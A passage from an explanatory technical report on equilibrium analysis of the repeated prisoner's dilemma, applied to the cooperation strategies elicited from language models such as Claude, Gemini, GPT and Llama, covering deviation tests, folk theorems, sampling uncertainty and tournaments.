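Subgame perfection covers every history, but the one-shot deviation principle makes it manageable to test. In a discounted game, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by departing from the strategy in one round and then returning to it. To see why, suppose a plan with many departures, perhaps infinitely many, is profitable. Departures far in the future carry almost no weight, so some plan with finitely many departures must also be profitable. Either the last of those departures is profitable by itself, or the player can drop it and still gain from the shorter plan. Repeating this step eventually leads to a single profitable departure.

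The principle applies to subgame perfection, not to Nash equilibrium. Suppose two Forgivers are cooperating and one defects once, then goes back to Forgiver's rule. They start taking turns exploiting each other, and the deviator earns 5/(1 + δ), which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating for any δ above 2/3. However, a player who keeps defecting earns more than one who never defects.

### Thresholds for the standard strategies

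Once a player has defected against GRIM, it can do no better than keep defecting, and permanent defection earns more than cooperation only when δ is below 1/2. After any defection, both players defect forever, and neither gains by deviating because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Two GRIM players therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 may have measured this threshold and learned nothing about the agents.

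Against tit-for-tat, permanent defection also stops beating cooperation at δ = 1/2. But alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which is worth 5/(1 + δ) and exceeds the 3 from steady cooperation until δ reaches 2/3. Tit-for-tat requires more patient players than GRIM because its punishment ends as soon as the deviator cooperates again.

Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. The one-shot deviation principle shows that this equilibrium fails to be subgame perfect at other values of δ as well as at 0.9. For each possible outcome of the previous round, the table compares following tit-for-tat with deviating from it once.

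| Last round | Following the rule earns | One departure earns | No gain from departing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 3 | 5/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| **CD** | 5/(1 + δ) | 3 | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| **DC** | 5δ/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| **DD** | 1 | 5δ/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ satisfies all four conditions.

Against Forgiver or win-stay lose-shift, a player who always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is worth

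(1 − δ)(5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) = (5 + δ)/(1 + δ).

This exceeds 3 exactly when 5 + δ exceeds 3 + 3δ, which holds for every δ below 1. One round at a payoff of 1, followed by full forgiveness, cancels the earlier gain of 2 only if the players weight both rounds equally.

LaPorte and colleagues give conditions that cover all these cases and every random variant of them. They apply to a strategy that cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after CC. At the payoffs used here, two players with such a strategy are in Nash equilibrium if and only if

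- 1 − p_CD − p_DD ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, so that permanent defection doesn't pay, and
- 3(1 − p_CD) − 2p_DC ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ, so that it doesn't pay to defect whenever the other cooperates and cooperate whenever the other punishes.

The conditions limit how generous an equilibrium strategy can be. A version of tit-for-tat that overlooks a defection with probability g has p_CD = p_DD = g and p_DC = 1. For very patient players, it remains an equilibrium as long as g is below 1/3. A strategy can forgive more often after CD if p_DC is lower, meaning that the player is less likely to return to cooperation after exploiting someone. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) gives much the same advice for noisy games, recommending a strategy that is not too vengeful but somewhat greedy.

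| Both players use | Nash equilibrium | Subgame perfect | Deviation that decides it | Long-run average with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | every δ | every δ | none pays | 1 |
| GRIM | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/2 | 5 − 4δ | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | δ ≥ 2/3 | never | 5/(1 + δ) | 2.25 |
| Forgiver | never | never | (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) | 2.75 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | never | never | (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) | 3 |
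| Always cooperate | never | never | 5 | 3 |

Ranking the strategies by equilibrium tests nearly reverses their ranking by how well they handle mistakes. GRIM passes every equilibrium test once δ reaches 1/2, but a single slip permanently ends cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from slips almost immediately but fails the equilibrium test at every δ. An analyst who looks only at the equilibrium columns would recommend a rather poor agent for any setting where mistakes happen.

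### How large a gain should count

Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift fail the equilibrium test, but the margin can be small. The gain from defecting forever is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.105 a round at δ = 0.9 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99 a match lasts 100 rounds on average, so the deviator collects about one extra point on top of 300. Two Forgivers are then in ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of ε = 0.02, but not with ε = 0.005.

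This explains why Pal and colleagues found that the strategies of all five models they studied were Nash equilibria at a stopping probability of 0, but only two were at 0.01. The two games are almost the same, except that gains of a hundredth of a point count in the second.

The exact verdict can also depend on differences too small for the data to detect. Suppose a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.98 instead of 1. At δ = 0.99, the condition on permanent defection becomes 0.02 ≥ 0.0101, which holds, so the pair is now in exact Nash equilibrium. An analyst who asks a model the same question 50 times and gets 50 cooperative answers can't exclude a true probability of 0.98, which would produce that result 36% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with both verdicts. Reporting the size of the largest gain from deviating is much more informative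 than reporting a yes or a no, and analysts should choose ε based on the stakes of the application before they look at the results.

### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain mutual cooperation by playing GRIM. The folk theorem extends this result to almost every other division of the payoffs. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published one. The theorem is stated in terms of feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs. A payoff pair is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it on average. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to when the player replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always get at least that by defecting.

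The discounted version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986, as Garrido-Merchán states it, has four conditions:

- The stage game is finite.
- All players see all actions.
- They can all observe a common random signal, such as a public coin toss.
- The set of feasible payoffs in which everyone gets more than their minmax payoff has as many dimensions as there are players.

Then for every payoff combination in that set, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any δ above it, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs. Without the public signal, equilibrium payoffs can still come arbitrarily close to that combination.

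For the prisoner's dilemma the proof is short. Choose a target, say v₁ for one player and v₂ for the other, both above 1. Let the public signal pick an outcome each round, with probabilities that average to the target, and have both players carry it out. If either does anything else, both defect for ever. Defecting out of turn gains at most 2 in the current round and costs vᵢ − 1 in every later one. It doesn't pay if 2(1 − δ) ≤ δ(vᵢ − 1), which rearranges to

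δ ≥ 2/(1 + vᵢ).

For mutual cooperation, with v = 3, this gives GRIM's threshold of 1/2.

In other games permanent punishment can hurt the punisher. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) changes one number in a prisoner's dilemma so that the second player gets −2 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. Once the first player has defected, the second would rather be exploited than carry out the threat of permanent defection. The general proof avoids this problem by having the other players hold the deviator to the minmax payoff for only a limited number of rounds. Play then moves to a phase that leaves everyone better off than the punishment did. A player who refuses to punish becomes the next target. The condition on dimensions lets the players reward those who punished without also rewarding the deviator.

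Agents with finite memory can come close to the payoffs of such strategies, by a theorem of Kalai and Stanford that Burkov and Chaib-draa cite. For any subgame perfect equilibrium and any ε above 0, there is a pair of strategies with finitely many internal states whose payoffs differ from the equilibrium's by less than ε, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating from them after any history. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of states is small.

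The folk theorem excludes very little. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out only payoffs below 1 and payoffs that no mixture of outcomes can produce. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of (4.3, 1.01), which the theorem allows even though one player gets most of the total payoff. The pair (4.9, 1.01) is excluded only because no mixture can produce it; when one player gets 1.01, the other can get at most about 4.33.

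Requiring a realistic δ doesn't narrow the set of equilibria much. By the inequality above, the lopsided pair needs δ of about 0.995, or matches of about 200 rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, with ten rounds on average, the players can still sustain any feasible pair in which both get at least 1.22. The theorem doesn't select among these equilibria, so the selection has to come from the agents' training, their prompts, or what they expect of each other. Garrido-Merchán adds that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and the discount factor at least as much as the learning method, so an experiment that compares methods has to hold memory and the discount factor constant.

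### When nobody knows the discount factor

The thresholds so far assume that both players know δ, which is a strong assumption for software agents. Their prompts may not specify when the game ends, or may give a probability that the program doesn't apply. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution concept that avoids this assumption. A pair of strategies is a Blackwell equilibrium if, for some threshold below 1, it is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every δ above that threshold. Players then only need to know that they are patient enough. The concept is named after David Blackwell, who introduced the same idea in 1962 for decision problems with a single agent.

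Two GRIM players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. Equilibria in which players randomise are much more sensitive to δ. For example, one strategy cooperates with probability 1/2 in the first round, always after CC, with probability 1/2 after CD or DC, and with probability 1/4 after DD. At δ = 0.8 this strategy is an equalizer, meaning that every opponent earns exactly 2.5 against it. Two players who use it are in Nash equilibrium, since neither can change their own payoff by switching strategy. At nearby values of δ, opponents' payoffs are no longer all equal and the equilibrium fails.

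| δ | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.73 | 2.42 |

At 0.7 a player should defect throughout and at 0.9 it should cooperate throughout, so in neither case is randomising a best reply.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that in any Blackwell equilibrium, players randomise only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round, given what the others are doing. A player who randomises between two actions must expect the same total payoff from both, and in a Blackwell equilibrium this must hold for a whole range of values of δ. The difference between the two totals is a sum of the form d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …, which can be zero throughout an interval only if every coefficient is zero, including d₀, the difference in current-round payoffs.

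In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always gives a higher payoff in the current round, by 1 or by 2, so no player randomises after any history in a Blackwell equilibrium of this game. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero nearly always randomises, if only slightly, so it can't be part of an exact Blackwell equilibrium. For Nash equilibrium, the restriction covers only histories that actually occur. It doesn't rule out generous tit-for-tat, because two players using that strategy never reach the histories in which they would randomise.

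Blackwell equilibrium still allows many outcomes when players see each other's actions. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, with a minmax payoff that accounts for the restriction on randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is still 1, so the set of possible outcomes is as large as before. Blackwell equilibrium rules out more outcomes when players see actions imperfectly. If each player gets only a private noisy signal of the other's action, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only Blackwell outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

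### Detecting deviations from a random strategy

Punishment strategies such as GRIM need a clear breach to react to. If two players have agreed always to cooperate, any defection is a breach. Suppose instead that each agent cooperates with probability 0.9 because that is how its model samples, and that both accept this. Each then earns an average of 2.89 per round. Retaliating at the first defection would usually end cooperation within ten rounds, since the chance of ten rounds without one is only 12%. But an agent that lowers its probability to 0.8 earns 3.08 at the other's expense, and the other cannot detect the change from any single round.

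GRIM fails when an opponent sees the sampled action but not the probability behind it. A program that makes models state their probabilities could show them to both players, and GRIM would then work again. Otherwise the opponent has to infer statistically from the actions whether the other player has deviated.

The Longterm TFT strategy in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) starts as tit-for-tat and counts how often the opponent answers cooperation with defection. Once it has enough observations, it keeps cooperating as long as that count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from noise alone. With 5% noise and 100 observations, the expected number is 5, and the strategy keeps cooperating after up to 9 defections.

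*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a version of the folk theorem. The players agree on probabilities, and each tests whether the other is keeping to them and switches permanently to punishment if the other fails. The test can trigger punishment of a player who kept the agreement (a false alarm) or miss one who didn't.

The first test gives each player a score that starts at 1. After every round, the observer multiplies the score by an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how likely the player's action was, then divides it by the agreed probability of that action. An honest player's score tends not to grow. With two players and a 5% limit on false alarms, punishment starts when a score reaches 40, and the limit holds however long the game lasts.

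This works faster against larger deviations. If the agreed probability of cooperating is 0.9 and a player defects in five of the first ten rounds, the score is about 61 and punishment has begun. If the player defects in exactly a fifth of rounds, the score takes about 140 rounds to reach 40. A match at δ = 0.99 usually ends before that, so an agent that lowers its probability of cooperating from 0.9 to 0.8 will usually go unpunished.

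The longer it takes to detect a deviation, the more patient players must be to sustain cooperation. With immediate detection, Capitaine and colleagues require δ to be at least (5 − v)/4 at the payoffs used here, which is 0.53 for v = 2.89. If detection takes τ rounds on average, δ^τ must meet this bound instead. Ignoring false alarms, δ must then be at least 0.94 when τ is 10 and 0.995 when τ is 140. Players can detect deviations faster by accepting more false alarms, but each false alarm ends cooperation between two players who did nothing wrong. The result is also only an ε-equilibrium, because no test can detect sufficiently small deviations.

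Another weakness of the running score is that it guarantees detection only when a player deviates to some fixed probability and stays there. An agent with a long record of good behaviour can start defecting and remain undetected for a long time, because the old rounds still count in its favour. The strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one.

Capitaine and colleagues' other test divides the game into batches of fixed length and checks the frequencies in each batch separately. Since a good record no longer carries over from one batch to the next, the test works against deviations of any kind, and the result is approximately subgame perfect except after a small share of unlikely histories. An agent can still move its permitted defections to the start of each batch, where discounting makes them slightly more valuable. Because every batch can trigger a false alarm,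 two honest players who play long enough will eventually punish each other.

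## Eliciting a model's strategy by asking about every recent history

To apply these formulas to a real model, an analyst needs numerical values for its cooperation probabilities. For each possible outcome of the previous round, Pal and colleagues tell the model what happened and ask for its next move. Economists call the general idea strategy elicitation. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) traces it to work by Selten in 1967, in which people stated a whole plan instead of playing move by move.

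### Five questions, fifty answers each

The prompt describes an "interaction with another agent" over "several rounds", with the total number of points as the final reward, and avoids the words that usually go with the prisoner's dilemma. One version asks about the first round and four others report a previous outcome. Pal and colleagues sent each version 50 times to each of five models. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model had that setting and ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were L, the cooperative move.

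| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest standard strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, loosely |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

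Dividing each cooperation count by 50 gives a memory-one strategy. All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and four never cooperate after being exploited. The models differ mainly in what they do after defecting, and the standard strategies also differ there.

The labels in the last column are rough, and the numbers are a better guide. Gemini gets the label "win-stay lose-shift" here with 21 out of 50 (42%) after mutual defection, but it gets the label "GRIM" in a later experiment with the same percentage.

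### Partners, rivals and the equilibrium verdicts

Pal and colleagues also sort the strategies into two classes that Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak defined in 2018. When both players use a partner strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each gets the full payoff of mutual cooperation, here 3, so no opponent can get more than 3 against a partner. A player using a rival strategy never gets less than the opponent.

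Always defect is a rival at every δ, and always cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival. GRIM is a partner when δ is at least 1/2. A defector outscores GRIM by 5 points in one round but not afterwards, so GRIM is a rival only in an endless game, where one round does not affect the average score.

When the stopping probability is zero, all five models' strategies are partners. At 1%, only GPT-4o's and Llama's still are, and the other three are no longer even Nash equilibria.

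The first verdict was easy for most of the models to earn. In an endless game, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and after CC, and always defects after CD, meets the previous section's equilibrium conditions whatever it does after DC and DD. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would therefore have passed with any answers to the last two questions. Gemini passes because two copies sooner or later reach mutual cooperation and stay there. Only Llama, which sometimes forgives a defection immediately, had a real constraint to meet.

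At a 1% stopping probability, the same kind of strategy passes only if it cooperates after mutual defection less than about 99% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection in all 50 answers, so a player gains by always defecting against them. Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift have the same known weakness. Gemini fails because it occasionally opens with defection. Against Gemini's strategy, a copy earns 2.96 per round, while a player who opens with cooperation can earn 2.98.

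These failures are small, since the best deviation gains about 0.01 per round against Claude and GPT-5 and 0.02 against Gemini. All five strategies would pass with a tolerance of 0.03. Pal and colleagues measure closeness differently, as the share of a million random memory-one opponents that earn more against the strategy than it earns against itself. That share is 2.01% for Claude, 0.82% for GPT-5 and below 0.01% for Gemini. It measures how common profitable deviations are, not how much they gain. The two measures rank the models differently, since Gemini has the smallest share but the largest gain.

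### Changing the stopping probability

The first prompt doesn't include the probability that the interaction ends. In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving a stopping probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. A higher value makes future punishment less of a deterrent, so a sensible player should forgive less and, if the probability is high enough, stop cooperating.

Claude used Forgiver at all four values. At 0.5, a permanent defector earns 3.67 per round against Forgiver, compared with 3 from cooperating. Adding the sentence made Llama switch from its forgiving strategy to GRIM, or something very close to it, whichever of the four values the sentence gave.

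GPT-5 did adapt to the stopping probability. Between the lowest probability and the highest, its cooperation after exploiting the other player fell from 43 times out of 50 to 9, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 50 to 32. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the stopping probability rose, while GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection went up and down. The supplement gives two conflicting sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o. Both sets show these patterns, but the size of the responses is uncertain. At a stopping probability of 0.5, for example, Gemini opened with cooperation 10 times out of 50 in one set and 23 in the other.

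The two models that moved in the direction theory predicts fail the equilibrium test at all four values. Llama passes at all four, and GPT-4o passes at all but the highest. Llama passes because it plays GRIM, which is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, as it is throughout the experiment. Its result is therefore not evidence that it took the stopping probability into account.

Earlier results are mixed too. *Playing Against the Machine* describes a study in which language models' cooperation hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating. Claude and Llama behave this way, but Gemini and GPT-5 don't. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small stopping probability. Pal and colleagues did not find this in GPT-4o.

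### Changing the payoffs

A third experiment varied the cost of cooperating, x, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection x, exploiting a cooperator 10 + x, and being exploited 0. A player therefore gains x by switching from cooperation to defection, whatever the other player does.

Claude again stayed with Forgiver from x = 0 to x = 9. A player who always defects against Forgiver alternates between payoffs of 10 + x and x, which average 5 + x per round in a long game. Defecting therefore earns more than cooperating once x exceeds 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 per round and a cooperator earns 10.

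The other models mostly became less cooperative as the cost rose:

- GPT-4o went from win-stay lose-shift at x = 0 and 1 to something close to GRIM from x = 2 on.
- Gemini opened with cooperation 50 times out of 50 at x = 0 and 5 times at x = 9.
- GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting the other player fell from 50 to 11 over the same range.
- Llama's willingness to cooperate after being exploited fell from 50 to 5 at x = 5, then rose to 47 at x = 10, where cooperation no longer benefits anyone.

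GPT-4o's strategy remained a partner for the widest range of costs. With a 1% stopping probability, it was a partner up to x = 8. GRIM itself would also be a partner at x = 9, but GPT-4o defected in the first round in 2 of 50 answers at that cost, which was enough to fail the test.

### Two rounds of memory

Pal and colleagues then reported the last two rounds to the models, which takes 21 questions instead of five. The extra round would make no difference to a model following a memory-one strategy, but it made a difference for most of the models.

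When the prompt showed only the last round, Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When it showed the last two, Claude always defected if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round, even if both had cooperated in the later one. Llama changed in the opposite direction. It cooperated in 26% of answers when shown only a round in which it had been exploited, and in 76% when the prompt added that both players had cooperated before that. It retaliated reliably only after being exploited twice in a row.

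A player can exploit that much generosity by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns about 3.7 per round against Llama's two-round strategy. Llama's one-round strategy was one of only two that passed at a 1% stopping probability, but its two-round strategy fails even when the stopping probability is nearly zero. Gemini's two-round strategy also fails, while those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are partners. Whether a model's strategy passes can therefore depend on how many rounds the questions mention.

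### Ten rounds with a known end

The models also played one another, with the full history in the prompt. Each of the 15 pairings, which included each model against itself, played one match per version of the prompt. When the models were told that the interaction would last at least 10 rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told that it would last exactly 10 rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match it played and never earlier, while the other four models cooperated in every round.

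GPT-5 thus scored 32 points to 27 against each of the other models, and 28 against itself. None of the models carried out the full backward induction.

When the prompt described a single interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected, choosing R in all 50 answers. Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 and Llama in all 50. The last of ten rounds gives a player the same incentives as a single interaction, but Claude and GPT-4o did not treat it as one.

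### Nine added instructions

Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the original prompt to see how easily the strategies change. The table gives the standard strategy nearest to each result, using the labels from their supplement.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | GRIM |
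| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | GRIM |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | GRIM | GRIM |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay lose-shift | GRIM | GRIM | Win-stay lose-shift | GRIM |
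| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

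The third instruction, to maximise the reward, is the most awkward for anyone deploying such an agent, because it is natural to write and it backfires. The original prompt already defined the reward as the player's own total, but adding this instruction turned three of the models into defectors. Two copies of a defector earn 1 each per round instead of 3. In a tournament between the five resulting strategies, the three defectors scored 6.78 each and Llama's GRIM scored 8.97.

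The friendliest instructions have the opposite fault. When told "Be a saint", four models cooperate even after being exploited, so a player that always defects gets a payoff of 5 against them in every round.

### Tournaments between the elicited strategies

For each of 15 experiments, Pal and colleagues used the payoff formula to compute a round-robin tournament between the five strategies. The experiments were the original one, "Play like a pro", the four stopping probabilities, and the costs from 1 to 9. They report that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments when each strategy also played a copy of itself, and conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

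The detailed tables in their supplement don't support this. In those tables, Claude comes first in only seven tournaments, counting ties, and last in two. GPT-4o and Gemini each win three outright.

In the original experiment the total scores were 14.9793 for GPT-5 and 14.9792 for Claude, out of a possible 15 for uninterrupted cooperation. In every pairing without Gemini, both players cooperated throughout and earned exactly 3 each. The ranking of the other four models therefore depended entirely on how each responded to Gemini's occasional opening defection. Forgiver did badly when cooperating meant giving up a lot. At x = 9, Gemini's strategy earned 13.62 per round against Claude's, which earned 5.03. So Forgiver's success seems to depend on there being few defectors among the entrants.

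### How much fifty answers can establish

Several of these results depend on a model never defecting after mutual cooperation, which 50 cooperative answers out of 50 can't establish. If the true defection rate is p, the chance of seeing no defection is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.058. A true rate near 6% is therefore compatible with the data. The confidence intervals in the supplement, which use a slightly different formula, extend to 7%.

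An error of this size sharply lowers GRIM's payoff. If two GRIM players each defect 5% of the time after mutual cooperation, both cooperate with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. Cooperation therefore ends with probability 0.0975 in each round and lasts about ten rounds on average. At δ = 0.99, each player earns 1.20 per round instead of 3. With the same 5% error, two Forgivers would each earn 2.55 and two win-stay lose-shift players 2.80.

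The upper limit on the defection rate falls slowly as the analyst collects more answers. With 300 answers and no defection, it falls to 1%, and cooperation between two GRIM players at that limit would still break down after about 50 rounds on average. To show that cooperation lasts 1,000 rounds on average, an analyst would need about 6,000 cooperative answers in a row.

The equilibrium results are even more fragile. With no added instruction, GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection in 50 of 50 answers and failed the test at a 1% stopping probability. When told to "Play like a pro", it cooperated in 49 of 50 and passed. GPT-4o changed from passing to failing, and one opening defection in 50 answers would have been enough to cause that.

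The confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty added by the temperature setting. At temperature zero, a model that gives L a probability of 0.7 still answers L every time, so 50 identical answers are weak evidence of how an agent would play at temperature 1. In theory, answers at temperature zero should not vary, yet Llama split 28 to 22 after mutual defection. This is probably because small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, in which case the 56% depends on the servers as well as the model.

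### Elicited answers and actual play

The method is especially useful because it covers histories that never occur in play. In the matches of at least ten rounds, all five models behaved identically, so observing those matches could not show how they respond to a defection. Asking the models about each recent history revealed that they had five different strategies.

An old worry about the method is that people's stated plans may not match their play. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* cites evidence that, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the strategies people state are distributed much like those researchers estimate from their moves. A broader 2011 survey found that behaviour was similar under both methods in most of the studies it covered.

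This reassurance doesn't necessarily apply to language models. A person who states a plan considers the whole game at once, while a model answers each question in a separate request, without seeing its other answers. Some questions also ask the model to suppose it made a move that it would not make. Claude never defected in the first round or after mutual cooperation, so against a cooperative partner it would never reach a history in which it had just defected while its partner cooperated.

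Small changes in how the questions are worded also matter. The second-round questions in the two-round experiment differ from the original ones only in saying "in the first round" instead of "in the previous round" and naming the current round as the second. The results match for Claude and GPT-4o, but after mutual defection, Llama's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 out of 50 and Gemini's fell from 21 to 4. Pal and colleagues describe the results as matching, but sampling error can't explain differences that large. The experiments also didn't swap the letters, so L meant cooperation in every prompt. A preference for L could have raised some of the intermediate rates, but it can't be the whole explanation, since all five models chose R after every previous outcome when instructed to exploit the other agent.

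The matches provide only a weak check on the elicited strategies. Gemini's elicited strategy opens with cooperation 82% of the time, and Gemini opened with cooperation in all 12 of its matches. If the 82% were right, 12 cooperative openings out of 12 would happen about 9% of the time.

The other big assumption is short memory. Liu and colleagues found that showing models more past rounds can make them cooperate less, an effect that questions about a single round can't detect. Asking about three rounds would take 85 questions, or 4,250 answers per model at 50 answers per question. An elicited memory-one strategy is therefore best read as an exact description of an agent that sees only one round, and as a hypothesis about how the same model plays when it sees the full transcript.

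### Later models

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the procedure on models released later in 2026. In the most similar approach, by Willis and colleagues, a model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this approach to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. The 75 resulting programs play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with the same four payoffs, and in some conditions each action has a 10% chance of flipping.

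Asking a model for a program avoids the main limitation of the five questions, because a program covers every history and can use as much memory as its code allows. But this measures the strategy the model designs on request, which may differ from how it plays when asked for a single move.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tests newer models against 13 fixed strategies, including always defect, random play, and one that punishes with longer and longer runs of defection. These opponents force a model into histories that two cooperative players would never produce, so ordinary matches show how it responds to defection.

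## Inferring strategies from matches and checking that they hold up

An analyst can also estimate a strategy from matches the agent has already played. Matches show how the agent behaves with a real transcript in its prompt, and they may be the only evidence when the analyst can't query the agent, as with a competitor's pricing software. But they give information only about histories that occurred.

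### Counting responses to the last round

The simplest estimate is a conditional cooperation rate. To estimate the probability of cooperating after CD, the analyst divides the number of times the agent cooperated right after CD by the number of times it could respond to CD. The rates for the four outcomes, together with the share of cooperative first moves, make up a memory-one strategy.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated these rates from seven tournaments between language models and fixed programs, with the payoffs used here. Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, all the agents played one another, and the strategies with the best average scores could gain copies for the next phase. Each prompt stated the stopping probability and showed up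 to 20 past moves. The table gives rates for two models in three tournaments with a 10% stopping probability.

| Model | Other players | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly classic strategies | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | The same, with a random player added back each phase | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
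| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly classic strategies | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same, with a random player added back each phase | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

A memory-one strategy responds to CD the same way against every opponent. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of the time among classic strategies and 47.3% among other models. If it was exploited at least 30 times in each tournament, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Its next move must have depended on more than the last round. This fits its written reasons, in many of which it mentioned the opponent's record or guessed the opponent's type. Each rate is therefore an average over the opponents in one tournament, and using it in the payoff formula could give the wrong payoff against other opponents.

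Some rates are also based on very little data. In a tournament with a 75% stopping probability, GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate of 16.7% comes from about six decisions, five of them retaliations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%. The model never had to respond to DC or DD, so it has no rate for either.

### Choosing opponents that separate the strategies

Suppose two agents cooperate in all 1,000 rounds of a match. The analyst has 999 observations of each agent's move after mutual cooperation (CC) and none after any other outcome, so the analyst can't infer from the match how either agent punishes defection.

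To find out which strategy an agent is playing, the analyst needs opponents that defect, and it takes different patterns of defection to tell different strategies apart. The early study *Playing repeated games with large language models* used three fixed opponents in ten-round matches. The table shows how often five standard strategies would defect against each opponent, and how often GPT-4 did.

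| Player | Against always cooperate | Against a player who defects only in round 1 | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Forgiver | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| GRIM | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4 (observed) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The study is best known for showing that GPT-4 never forgave a single defection. That result alone fits win-stay lose-shift as well as GRIM, because the two strategies differ after mutual defection (DD), which never occurs when the other player defects only once. Ruling out win-stay lose-shift requires the match against a constant defector.

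The label GRIM applies only to this prompt, which announced ten rounds. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3. When they instead told it that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most points. GPT-4 was the newest model in the 2023 preprint, and the 2025 journal version added Claude 2 and Llama 2, so these results come from older models.

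### Comparing a menu of strategies by likelihood

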